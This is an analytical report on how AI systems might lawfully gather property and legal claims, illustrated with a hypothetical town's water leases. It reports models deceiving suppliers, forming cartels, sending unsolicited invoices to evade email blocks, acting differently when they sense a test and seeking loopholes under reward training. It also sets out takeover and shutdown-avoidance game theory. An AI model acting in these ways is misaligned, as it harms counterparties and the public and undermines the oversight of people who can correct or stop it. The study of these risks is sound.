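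European competition law is stricter because it treats companies under common control as a single undertaking if they act as one on the market. In *Sumal* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a customer harmed by a truck cartel could claim damages from a manufacturer's Spanish subsidiary for what its German parent had done, as long as the subsidiary's business was connected with the cartel.

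Outside such special rules, LoPucki notes, courts often apply the law of the place of formation when deciding whether to disregard a company's separate existence. That would help the M-corps less than it seems to, because the Marshall Islands' company statute adopts Delaware case law that does not conflict with its own provisions. Delaware judges are reluctant to disregard a company's separate existence, but they will do so to prevent fraud or serious injustice. Emptying a company as soon as a regulator approached would be a strong example.

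Proving common control might still be as difficult as it would be for Ellerton to link its tenant to the fund that bought the lease. But the group's main defence, moving assets to sister companies, could also be good evidence against it. If the assets moved within minutes of a regulator's letter, and the sister companies paid little or nothing for them, a judge could reasonably conclude that one controller was behind all the companies.

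### Refusing to register foreign companies

An American state can require a foreign company to register before doing business there. LoPucki points out that states generally ask only for basic details, a local agent who can receive legal papers, and a fee. A state could ask for more, such as the name of a human who controls the company, and refuse to register a company that could not provide it.

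Refusing to register an AI's company would be useful if the AI was collecting legal claims, because many states do not let an unregistered foreign company sue in their courts over business it did there. If the town of Ellerton stopped supplying water to the company's customers, the company could not sue the town. Many states apply the same bar to anyone who buys the claim, so selling it to a sister company would not help.

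The bar is limited, though. An unregistered company's contracts usually remain valid, and it can defend itself if sued. Many states do not count owning property as doing business, so the company might be able to buy land without registering. The US Constitution also limits how far a state can obstruct trade across its borders. Mississippi's courts refused to hear a Tennessee cotton merchant's claim against a farmer because the merchant was not registered there. In *Allenberg Cotton v Pittman* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that they had to hear it because the contract was part of interstate commerce. An M-corp that traded online from the Marshall Islands might make a similar argument.

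Congress could remove most of that obstacle, since it has the power to regulate foreign and interstate commerce. States can also restrict who owns land. Florida and Texas already bar many buyers with links to China from owning certain property. These laws have drawn lawsuits, and enforcing them requires knowing the buyer's true connections.

The M-corps could respond by forming a Delaware subsidiary, which would be an American company with a foreign owner. Refusing to register foreign companies would not keep the subsidiary out, so a state would have to apply the same test of human control to every company, including those formed in other states, and enforce that test whenever a company bought land or opened a bank account.

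## Are AI systems able to do this?

AI systems can already do much of the routine work needed to gather legal claims, such as finding suppliers, bargaining, hiring staff and searching rules for gaps. They are much worse at making money, and most of the real businesses they have run so far have lost money. There appear to be no publicly known cases of an AI gathering legal claims for its own goals.

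### A shop with an AI manager

The AI agent Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 10 April 2026. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the experiment, gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants, chose the stock and set the prices. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

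The founders were right. A week after the opening, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described a shop with no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and too many candles. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to about $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The full loss may be larger, because rent is $7,500 a month and there are also wages and computing costs.

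Luna does not legally own Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as owner. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also employs the two full-time workers Luna hired. Like the agent that bought Maria's boiler, Luna makes deals that bind the people using it.

Accounts differ on how much Luna does alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when stuck. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, mistaking it for a loose coaster. Carson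 still called Luna a "decent manager".

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

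One struggling shop is weak evidence about AI in general. A human manager might also lose money selling candles in an expensive district, and Andon Labs has no identical human-run shop for comparison. AI has done better with simpler businesses. An early AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its stock, but by the end of 2025 the best models could run one at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account.

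### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs gave AI systems more freedom in a test that began on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The models chose what to sell, built the websites and bought advertising. All fifteen businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

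| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents together took in $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. Astra came first because it spent very little. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay.

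Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. An AI that did this would be bad at collecting contracts, since it could open accounts on very few sites. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Neon twice made one up. These differences probably come from how each company trained its model, so a misaligned AI might not refuse to do either of these things.

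The test lasted only three days, and few human founders make a profit that soon. Five businesses per model is also a small sample. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which many new businesses rely on.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), an earlier experiment, had no such ban. It gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as it could. After 72 hours, their only revenue was $5 that one model had paid itself.

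One of the seven, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, tried to sell audits of computer code. When email providers blocked its advertising, it started sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would email them to the recipients. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices after people complained.

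An invoice for something nobody ordered does not create a debt, so Qwen had no valid claims. But some people pay any official-looking bill, and the debt-buyer cases show that a court may grant a judgment on a bad claim if the defendant never answers. Qwen did not try to sue anyone. Its recorded reasoning described the invoices as a way around the limits on its email and a legitimate way to sell.

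### A simulated year of vending

Testing models on real businesses is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with refunds. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515, which is 31 times its starting money. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, though this is not an actual player's score.

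A model may also behave differently if it detects that the business is simulated. In one such test, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to the Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). It recalled details of the test from a published paper and treated failing suppliers and angry customers as possible parts of the test. It also placed small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect its response to being tested more than its ability to run a business. Conversely, a model with information about a test's hidden rules could do better in the test than in a real business.

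### Bargaining

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence about how models negotiate. It found that all three models deceived simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

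An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier, claiming to have "a competing distributor quoting lower". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in other business simulations.

Such tactics might win lower prices, but they would produce weak legal claims. A supplier who discovered a lie might get the contract set aside, and price-fixing is illegal in the United States and the EU.

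Fable 5 also had a plan that would be harder to challenge, which was to turn a rival into a wholesale customer and so lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A contract to supply a competitor is normally lawful, although competition law might apply if the supplier became dominant. Ellerton would have the same worry on a larger scale, since each lease is valid and the danger comes from how much the other side depends on the AI.

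These suppliers were simulated, so the results do not show how well the models would negotiate against an experienced human, or whether a model could persuade Ellerton's lawyer to accept a bad lease.

### Finding flaws in statutes

In 2017, several members of Australia's Parliament turned out to be ineligible because they held a second citizenship under foreign law. The constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government's majority was in danger.

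*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses this case to define a new kind of risk. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone finds it, without needing a lawsuit, and that takes weeks or months to fix. The name comes from "zero-day" flaws in software, which attackers can use before anyone has fixed them. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI could save up such flaws and use them to paralyse a regulator at a critical moment.

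An AI gathering leases would look for different flaws, such as a gap in the limits on what a New York town can lease. But it would need the same skill of following definitions and exceptions through long statutes to work out their combined effect.

To measure that skill, volunteer lawyers wrote puzzles by taking real legislation and changing a clause that other parts depended on. The new text looked sensible but stopped the law from working as intended. In one puzzle, the revised definitions still fitted the plain meaning of the words but left out conduct that the statute was supposed to prohibit. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to write.

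The models received the original legislation and the altered version. Each had to act as a reviewer for Australia's parliamentary drafting office, find the serious flaw and explain why it mattered. Another AI then compared each answer with the lawyer's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models, solving 10% of the puzzles. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 23.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.67%, and the other four models scored between 1.85% and 5.19%. The intervals overlap too much to tell which model is best.

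The test was in some ways easier than real legal research, because the models could compare the two versions and the lawyers had cut the statutes down to the relevant parts. It was also harder in some ways, because the models could not search the internet and each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different real flaw would get no credit. The AI judge agreed with human graders on all 25 answers used to check it, but the judge, o3, was also one of the six models being tested.

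The greatest limitation is that all six models date from the first half of 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the low scores are poor evidence that today's systems would fail.

### Finding loopholes without being asked

A small experiment now resembles Bruce Schneier's thought experiment about a profit-seeking AI. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory settings, called SocioHack, and trained a model to score well in them without telling it to look for loopholes.

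They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A round of training worked like this:

1. The model read the rules, its role and how it would be scored. It then wrote several plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model turned each plan into specific actions, worked out their effects and gave the result a score.
3. A plan that broke the current rules earned no reward. Other plans earned more if they beat the best score so far or ranked higher than the rest of their group.
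4. When a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule to close it, and the model had to find another way to score.

Thirty-two of the settings came from real regulations, on subjects such as drug patents and bankruptcy, with later reforms removed. This let the researchers check whether the model rediscovered the loopholes those reforms had closed. It found 61.25% of them, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known reform.

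In a setting about airline tickets, the trained model proposed that a traveller going from A to B buy a ticket from A to C through B, which can cost less than a direct flight to B, and leave at the connection. It also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. Its plan touched on nine of the ten reforms in that setting. But the plan is closer to a concealed breach of contract than to perfect compliance, because an airline in this simulation could punish travellers who broke its terms, and keeping accounts separate is mainly a way to avoid being caught.

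In the patent setting, the model found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that Congress has only debated closing.

It is unclear how much of this the model learned from the training. When Liu and colleagues drew many answers from the untrained model, those answers covered 53.75% of the historical reforms. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes before, since travel websites have discussed the airline trick for years. Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the trained model also found 52.1% of the loopholes planted in invented worlds, though the untrained model found 60.6%. The experiment is better evidence that rewarding a model for results brings out loophole-seeking than that it creates a new ability.

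Ordinary safeguards did little to stop models from finding loopholes. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. The model flagged only 37% of its own loophole strategies as exploitative when asked to review them. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times heavier mostly delayed the first discovery. Four other models given the same training found between 46% and 52% of the historical reforms.

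Nobody tried the plans on a real airline or regulator, and a simulation cannot show whether a judge would look past the wording of a rule to its purpose. The models were also fairly small, with published weights, and were not the strongest available. The finding about refusals may matter more for misaligned AI, because an AI given an ordinary instruction to earn money could end up exploiting legal gaps even though nobody, including its developers, asked it to.

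### Preparing lawsuits

A company gains little from legal claims it cannot take to court. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, an AI tool helped law students check requests for default judgment faster and more accurately. This suggests that AI can help with routine legal work, but the students made the decisions, so the study does not show that an AI could conduct a case alone.

An AI-run company would usually have to hire a lawyer anyway, because American courts generally do not let a company represent itself outside small claims court. The lawyer would be responsible for each filing and could refuse to make it. Cheaper drafting would help most with large numbers of simple claims that nobody defends, as it already helps debt buyers. It would help less against an opponent like Ellerton, which would contest the facts.

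### How fast could its holdings grow?

Suppose an AI with these abilities started with $1 million and reinvested everything. World household wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so to own 1% of it the AI would need $5 trillion, or 5 million times its starting sum. If its holdings grew at a rate *r* each year, this would take ln(5,000,000) / ln(1 + *r*) years.

| Growth per year | If world wealth stays the same | If world wealth grows 5% a year |
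|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 years | 332 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 43 years |
| 100% | 22 years | 24 years |

The 10% row uses roughly the rate of return in Yampolskiy's calculation. The growth rate matters far more than the exact figure for world wealth. If world wealth were 50% larger, an AI whose wealth grew by 50% a year would need only one more year. The calculation assumes that the AI keeps up the same growth rate throughout, pays no tax and never suffers a serious loss.

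Such rates are common in very small businesses but almost unknown in very large ones. The best model in the vending-machine test multiplied its money by 31 in a simulated year. At that pace, $1 million would become $5 trillion in under five years. But a second machine on the same corner would earn less than the first, and a thousandth might earn nothing. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful investment fund in history, reportedly averaged about 66% a year before fees over three decades. Its managers limited it to around $10 billion and paid out the profits because its trading methods worked less well with more money.

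An AI doubling its wealth every year would have to gain about $2.5 trillion in the final year, roughly 2% of the world's annual output. Buying on that scale would push up prices, and competitors with similar AI systems would be looking for the same bargains. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, the AI's holdings might grow faster too, but so would everyone else's, so its share of total wealth would rise more slowly than its holdings.

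Even 1% of world wealth would not by itself give an AI control. The chipmaker Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, and it still had to obey American export rules. An AI could have more influence with much less wealth if it concentrated its claims on things that people cannot easily replace, such as one region's water.

### Has any AI done this for itself?

In these experiments, humans chose the goal, supplied the money and could stop the AI. Qwen's invoices and Fable 5's plan for its rival come closest to an AI gathering claims, but both models were following instructions to make money, and neither is known to have pursued it for any other purpose.

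The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because an AI that ran a company through a nominee would look much like any other business, and its landlord and bank would have little reason to investigate. AI systems' poor results in running businesses are better evidence that nothing large is happening yet, since an AI that cannot run a gift shop at a profit is unlikely to be secretly acquiring large assets such as reservoirs. That evidence will weaken as the models improve.

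## Would states keep enforcing the claims?

States would probably keep enforcing an AI's claims as long as each one looked like ordinary business. They could stop later, because a legal right lasts only while a state upholds it, but stopping can take decades. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the East India Company's government in India in 1773 but did not end the Company's rule until 1858.

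### Who does the enforcing?

In colonial Africa, the Europeans who enforced the treaties lost nothing under them. The chiefs of Ngombi gave up their sovereignty, and European officers decided what the treaty meant. An AI would have no outside power to enforce its claims. If Ellerton locked the company's engineers out of the pumping station, the company would have to ask a New York judge for an order and rely on the county sheriff to carry it out. The judge and sheriff might be Ellerton water customers themselves, and local voters may have elected them.

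Officials sometimes refuse to enforce valid claims. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, stopped carrying out foreclosure evictions, although the banks' mortgages were still valid. He did so because many of the people his deputies were evicting were tenants who had paid their rent and knew nothing of their landlord's debts. He resumed evictions within weeks, with better checks in place.

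### What a state can take back

Even if an AI owned half the reservoirs in New York, the legislature could change the law that made it the owner. The state could also dissolve the AI's companies, which *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats as an existing off-switch. If a state recognised an AI as having basic human rights, officials would have to justify switching it off. The paper argues that American law would still let them switch it off, especially if they saved the system and could restart it.

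Dissolving a company is harder than this suggests, at least in the United States. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group registered in the state, over its leaders' alleged misuse of its money. In 2022 a judge dismissed the request for dissolution because the alleged wrongs had not harmed the public enough to justify ending the organisation.

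Dissolving the company would not give Ellerton its waterworks back either. While winding up, the company would sell the lease to somebody else, and any money left after paying its creditors might go to another company that the same AI controlled.

Ellerton would probably need a compulsory purchase to recover the waterworks. The US Constitution lets governments take private property for public use if they pay just compensation, and this requirement protects companies as well as people. Missoula, Montana, went to court in 2014 to take its water system from a company that the investment firm Carlyle owned. A panel valued the system at $88.6 million, and the city took over in 2017. If Ellerton's lease was worth $30 million, the town would have to pay $5,000 for each of its 6,000 residents.

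The AI would be just as rich after such a purchase, and could spend the money on another town's water. But it would have lost its power over Ellerton, which matters more for control than its wealth does.

Regulation is cheaper. In *Munn v Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what grain warehouses could charge, because the public depended on them. New York could likewise cap Ellerton's water charges, as long as the company still earned a fair return. It could also tax companies that no human controls more heavily. Governments can generally confiscate property without paying for it only if the property is linked to a crime, and an AI that kept to the law would not create such a link.

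Courts have let governments do more in an emergency. In 1933, when farmers across the Midwest were losing their land, Minnesota let its courts postpone foreclosures. The Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, but the Supreme Court upheld the law the next year in *Home Building & Loan v Blaisdell*, partly because the relief was temporary. An American government would therefore have several lawful ways to reduce an AI's control over a town's water, though it is less clear that it would want to.

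### Why states lend their force to private claims

The law professor Katharina Pistor, in *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of a book on how law creates wealth, describes capital as an ordinary asset to which lawyers have added legal protection. The protection has four parts, and Ellerton's lease has at least some of each:

- **Priority** ranks one claim above others. If the town later promised the same land to a farmer, the company's lease would come first.
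- **Durability** makes the claim last. The lease runs for 40 years, and the company that holds it need never die.
- **Universality** makes the claim hold against everyone. The lease binds residents who never saw it and board members who have not yet been elected.
- **Convertibility** lets the holder turn the asset into state-backed money when private buyers disappear. The lease has this only weakly, since the company can sell it but has no guarantee of a buyer.

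Private lawyers do most of this work with tools the state provides, and the state then enforces the result whether or not it helped design it. Owners therefore don't need to capture the government. Pistor argues that states go along with this because growth raises tax revenue and makes borrowing easier, and because voters judge governments by growth. Courts strike down some of the lawyers' schemes, but many never face a challenge, and some make their owners rich before they fail. *Capital's global rule*, a later article by Pistor, goes further and says that capital at times hijacks the state's powers of coercion.

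Pistor writes about human owners, but her argument doesn't depend on the owner being human. At present only the richest clients can hire the most skilful lawyers, and AI might weaken that limit by making the same skill cheap.

The same history includes claims that states stopped protecting. English landowners lost their long-standing special protection from creditors in the late nineteenth century. American law once treated enslaved people as property that owners could pledge for loans, and it took a civil war to end those claims without compensation. Britain had ended slavery in most of its colonies three decades earlier, but paid the owners £20 million. So states can cancel even very valuable property rights, though the owners may fight or demand a high price.

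### Why a government might hold back

An investment treaty may protect a foreign owner. In thousands of these treaties, states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation, and many let the investor take the state to arbitration. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company, after finding that Russia had used tax bills to bankrupt the company and take its assets. Russia kept the assets and has not paid. These treaties therefore mostly restrain governments that care about obeying such rulings or that own property abroad the investor could seize.

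Innocent people may also have a stake in the AI's property. Suppose a teachers' pension fund has lent Ellerton's tenant $20 million, with the lease as security. Cancelling the lease would hurt retired teachers, who would get far more sympathy than the company. The government could compensate them separately, but it would have to find the money.

Ellerton might also have no one left who knows how to run its waterworks. After ten years in which software had set the water pressure, ordered the chemicals and planned the repairs, the engineers who understood the old system would have retired. When a water company is failing, British law lets a court appoint a special administrator, who keeps the water running while the owners lose control. This works only if the administrator can find people who understand the plant, or software that will accept a new operator's commands.

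Lobbying could also help keep the claims enforced. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear of companies with no humans behind them "lobbying politicians, suing you in court". American companies can already spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising. Public opinion is an obstacle. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control. But the poll asked about AI's status in general, and voters might answer differently if their own pensions or water supply were at risk.

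Even a willing government might not see the problem, because some harms become visible only when someone adds up many small decisions. Kolt warns that AI agents could make huge numbers of quick decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, some failures emerge only across the whole population of agents, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

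The 300 water leases would be easy to miss in this way. At $10 million each, they would cost $3 billion in total, enough to interest a regulator. But American companies have to notify the federal competition authorities only of large acquisitions, and purchases from state and local governments are exempt. Each town would know about its own lease, but nobody would be required to keep track of how many there were overall.

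### How long Britain took to end Company rule

The English East India Company is a useful test case because, as a private company, it gained the powers of a government but depended on a state that could abolish it. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter. In 1765, after its army had won a decisive battle, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and neighbouring provinces.

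According to Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, the East India Company had an annual territorial revenue of £7 million, an army of 60,000 and power over some 30 million people, more than four times the population of Great Britain. He told the House of Commons that nobody in its territory ate a mouthful of rice without the Company's permission.

The British state had tied itself to the Company long before. Investors had lent the government £2 million in 1698 in return for trading rights, and Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying the loan. From 1767 the Company also agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. *From Ledger to Budget* reports that members of Parliament and prime ministers were deeply involved in the Company's finances from then on.

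A famine that began in 1769 killed millions in Bengal, but the Company continued to rule. In 1772, the Company's shortage of money forced the government to intervene. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* recounts that committees severely criticised the Company and the prime minister, Lord North, thought the Crown would govern its territory better. But the laws of 1773 gave the Company a loan, put it under some supervision, and left it in charge.

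Burke was speaking for a bill that would have handed the Company's government to commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents called it an attack on "chartered rights". Burke accepted that the rights were valid, and that the Company had bought them with money "honestly and fairly paid". But he argued that all power over other people is a trust, which ends if the holder abuses it. He said Parliament had sold "our authority, not our controul", and that it had no right to sell its duties.

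This is a good answer to an owner who says that everything was legal, because a lawful purchase doesn't settle whether the buyer may keep power over other people. But Burke would have revoked the charter only if the matter was important and the abuse was great, habitual and impossible for the Company to cure. An AI that had bought its leases honestly and managed them well would meet only the first condition, even if it planned to misuse them once it was strong enough.

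The bill passed the Commons and failed in the Lords that December. Wilkinson, in *India Bill*, blames George III, who let it be known that he would treat anyone who voted for it as a personal enemy. Opponents also feared that the ministers would use the Company's jobs to keep themselves in power. An act of 1784 put the Company under a government board, and that system did not fundamentally change until 1858, according to *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937).

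In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's trade but let it govern for another twenty years. The same act guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian revenues and set up a fund, which Hansard calls the Security Fund, to eventually repay their capital. The Crown took over the Company's territory and army in 1858, after a major rebellion in India, but the dividends continued until 30 April 1874, the date fixed by the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*. The British Library's *Registers of Dividends payable and Holders of Stock paid off* list the shareholders whose holdings ended that day.

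The British state did take power from the East India Company, and it never had to fight the Company's army. But it did so 85 years after its first serious attempt to regulate the Company, and it paid the owners in full. The people of India went from being ruled by the Company to being ruled by the British government. Similarly, a government that seized an AI's holdings might keep the AI on to run them.

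Unlike the people of Bengal, Ellerton's residents can vote for the government that enforces the claims. But the Company also had limits that an AI might not. Its orders took months to reach Calcutta, and its officers were mostly British subjects who would not have fought the Crown on its behalf. An AI could act much faster, and the software carrying out its orders might obey no one else.

### States that need people less

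Votes may not protect Ellerton forever. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and widen political rights. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. It could also use machines to carry out orders like the ones Tom Dart refused.

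This could happen without any AI planning it, because companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would automate their offices and armies to keep up with rivals. Attempts to fix one problem could worsen another. For example, if a government shared the profits from AI with people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on it for their income and have less power to resist it.

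Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. People there do have little say in how their country is run, which is closer to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

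The oil states also show a gap in the argument, at least as it applies to an AI's property. A government that no longer needed its citizens would not have to respect the AI's claims either. Venezuela depended on oil revenue in the 1970s and still nationalised the foreign oil companies, and Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of its main producer. Both could do so because the oil stayed in the ground and engineers would work for a new owner. A government would find it much harder to take a power station from an AI if only the AI could run it.

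Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios include only the pressures that make things worse. In them, societies slide towards disaster with no real opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies. People also react to what they expect to happen, so a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will. An AI's property could be vulnerable in the same way, because lenders who expected a government to cancel AI-held leases would stop accepting them as security before any law had changed.

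Kulveit and colleagues are not sure that people would notice what was happening and work together to stop it. Economic growth could hide people's loss of influence, and economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another. Jedlička is more convincing about the near future, when people can still vote, strike and staff the courts. Kulveit and colleagues describe a later stage, when those actions might have lost much of their force. A government would therefore find it much easier to cancel an AI's claims early, when it would also have the least evidence of danger.

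### When AI helps to make the law

A state's power to cancel claims protects people only if people decide how to use it. Kolt expects AI to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as use them, and some of this has begun. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a law about water meters, and his colleagues passed it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI in national lawmaking, the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with it, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions.

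Kolt worries that an AI with influence over the rules for AI could "write its own law". It might draft looser cryptocurrency rules, for example, and then benefit from them. Most legal AI tools are also likely to run on a few models, so one model's bias could affect a bill, the advice on the bill and a later ruling on its meaning.

Suppose New York's legislators ask an AI to draft a bill that limits how many public water systems an AI-run company may lease. The draft's definition of "AI-run" excludes any company with a human director, however little the director does. A legislator's assistant checks the draft with another copy of the same model, which finds nothing wrong. If the bill passed, New York would still have all its powers over property, but the limit wouldn't apply to companies that an AI runs with a human director in name only.

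Nobody has shown that an AI has slanted a real law in this way. In the cases Kolt describes, people asked for the AI's help and still made the final decision. AI could also strengthen the state. Kolt expects it to help detect tax evasion and fraud, and the same tools could find 300 similar leases and trace them to one controller. That would depend largely on whether officials used AI systems independent of the companies they were investigating, and whether enough officials could still check the systems' work themselves.

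### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for, how much it spends without supervision, and how large a part it plays in lobbying and legal decisions. Some of these measures would be directly relevant to whether a state could still refuse to enforce an AI's claims.

| What to watch | The state can still refuse | Refusal is becoming difficult |
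|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Most comes from people's earnings | Most comes from AI-run companies |
| Essential services | Staff can run them without the owner's AI, and practise doing so | Nobody knows how to |
| Court orders against AI-run companies | Officials carry them out promptly | Officials delay or settle because they fear disruption |
| New laws | People can understand and check them without AI | The same few models draft, check and interpret them |
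| Lobbying | Officials know who controls the companies that approach them | AI-run companies shape the rules on their own property |

The US government still depends heavily on people for tax revenue, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Court orders would be the most informative sign, because they would show whether a government is willing to act as well as whether it can. No government is known to have tried to take an essential service from an AI-run company. As a rough comparison, the city of Missoula needed about three years to take one water system from human owners who could not switch off the pumps unnoticed.

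## Is lawful accumulation by AI a danger or a protection?

Lawful accumulation by AI could be both a danger and a protection. An AI that owned property and traded with people would lose something by turning on them, so it would have a reason to stay peaceful. But the same wealth could make it strong enough to do without them. The case for protection is strongest while AIs still need human work or are deterred by human courts.

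### Why each side might strike first

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make the fullest case that lawful accumulation by AI is a protection. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue in their own right, because this would make a catastrophic conflict less likely.

The argument concerns a misaligned AI of roughly human ability that can plan around what people will do. Under present law, its developer owns it and may shut it down or retrain it at will, and has good reason to if the AI pursues the wrong goals. The AI can't achieve those goals once it is off, so it has a reason to disable people first.

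Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between AIs and humans. Each side can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as a human attack. In the table, the first number in each pair is what the AIs get and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
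| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans are peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. So the AIs do better by attacking no matter what humans do, and humans face the same incentives. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

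The result depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is better than being attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs or changing their goals might do more. People could still make an AI work for them, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation, but they would have to treat it somewhat better.

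| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. But this peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to share. They have 5,000 here, but if attacking caused greater losses and a successful attack brought in only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the law, because every improvement in its treatment would leave them with less.

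### How contracts change the numbers

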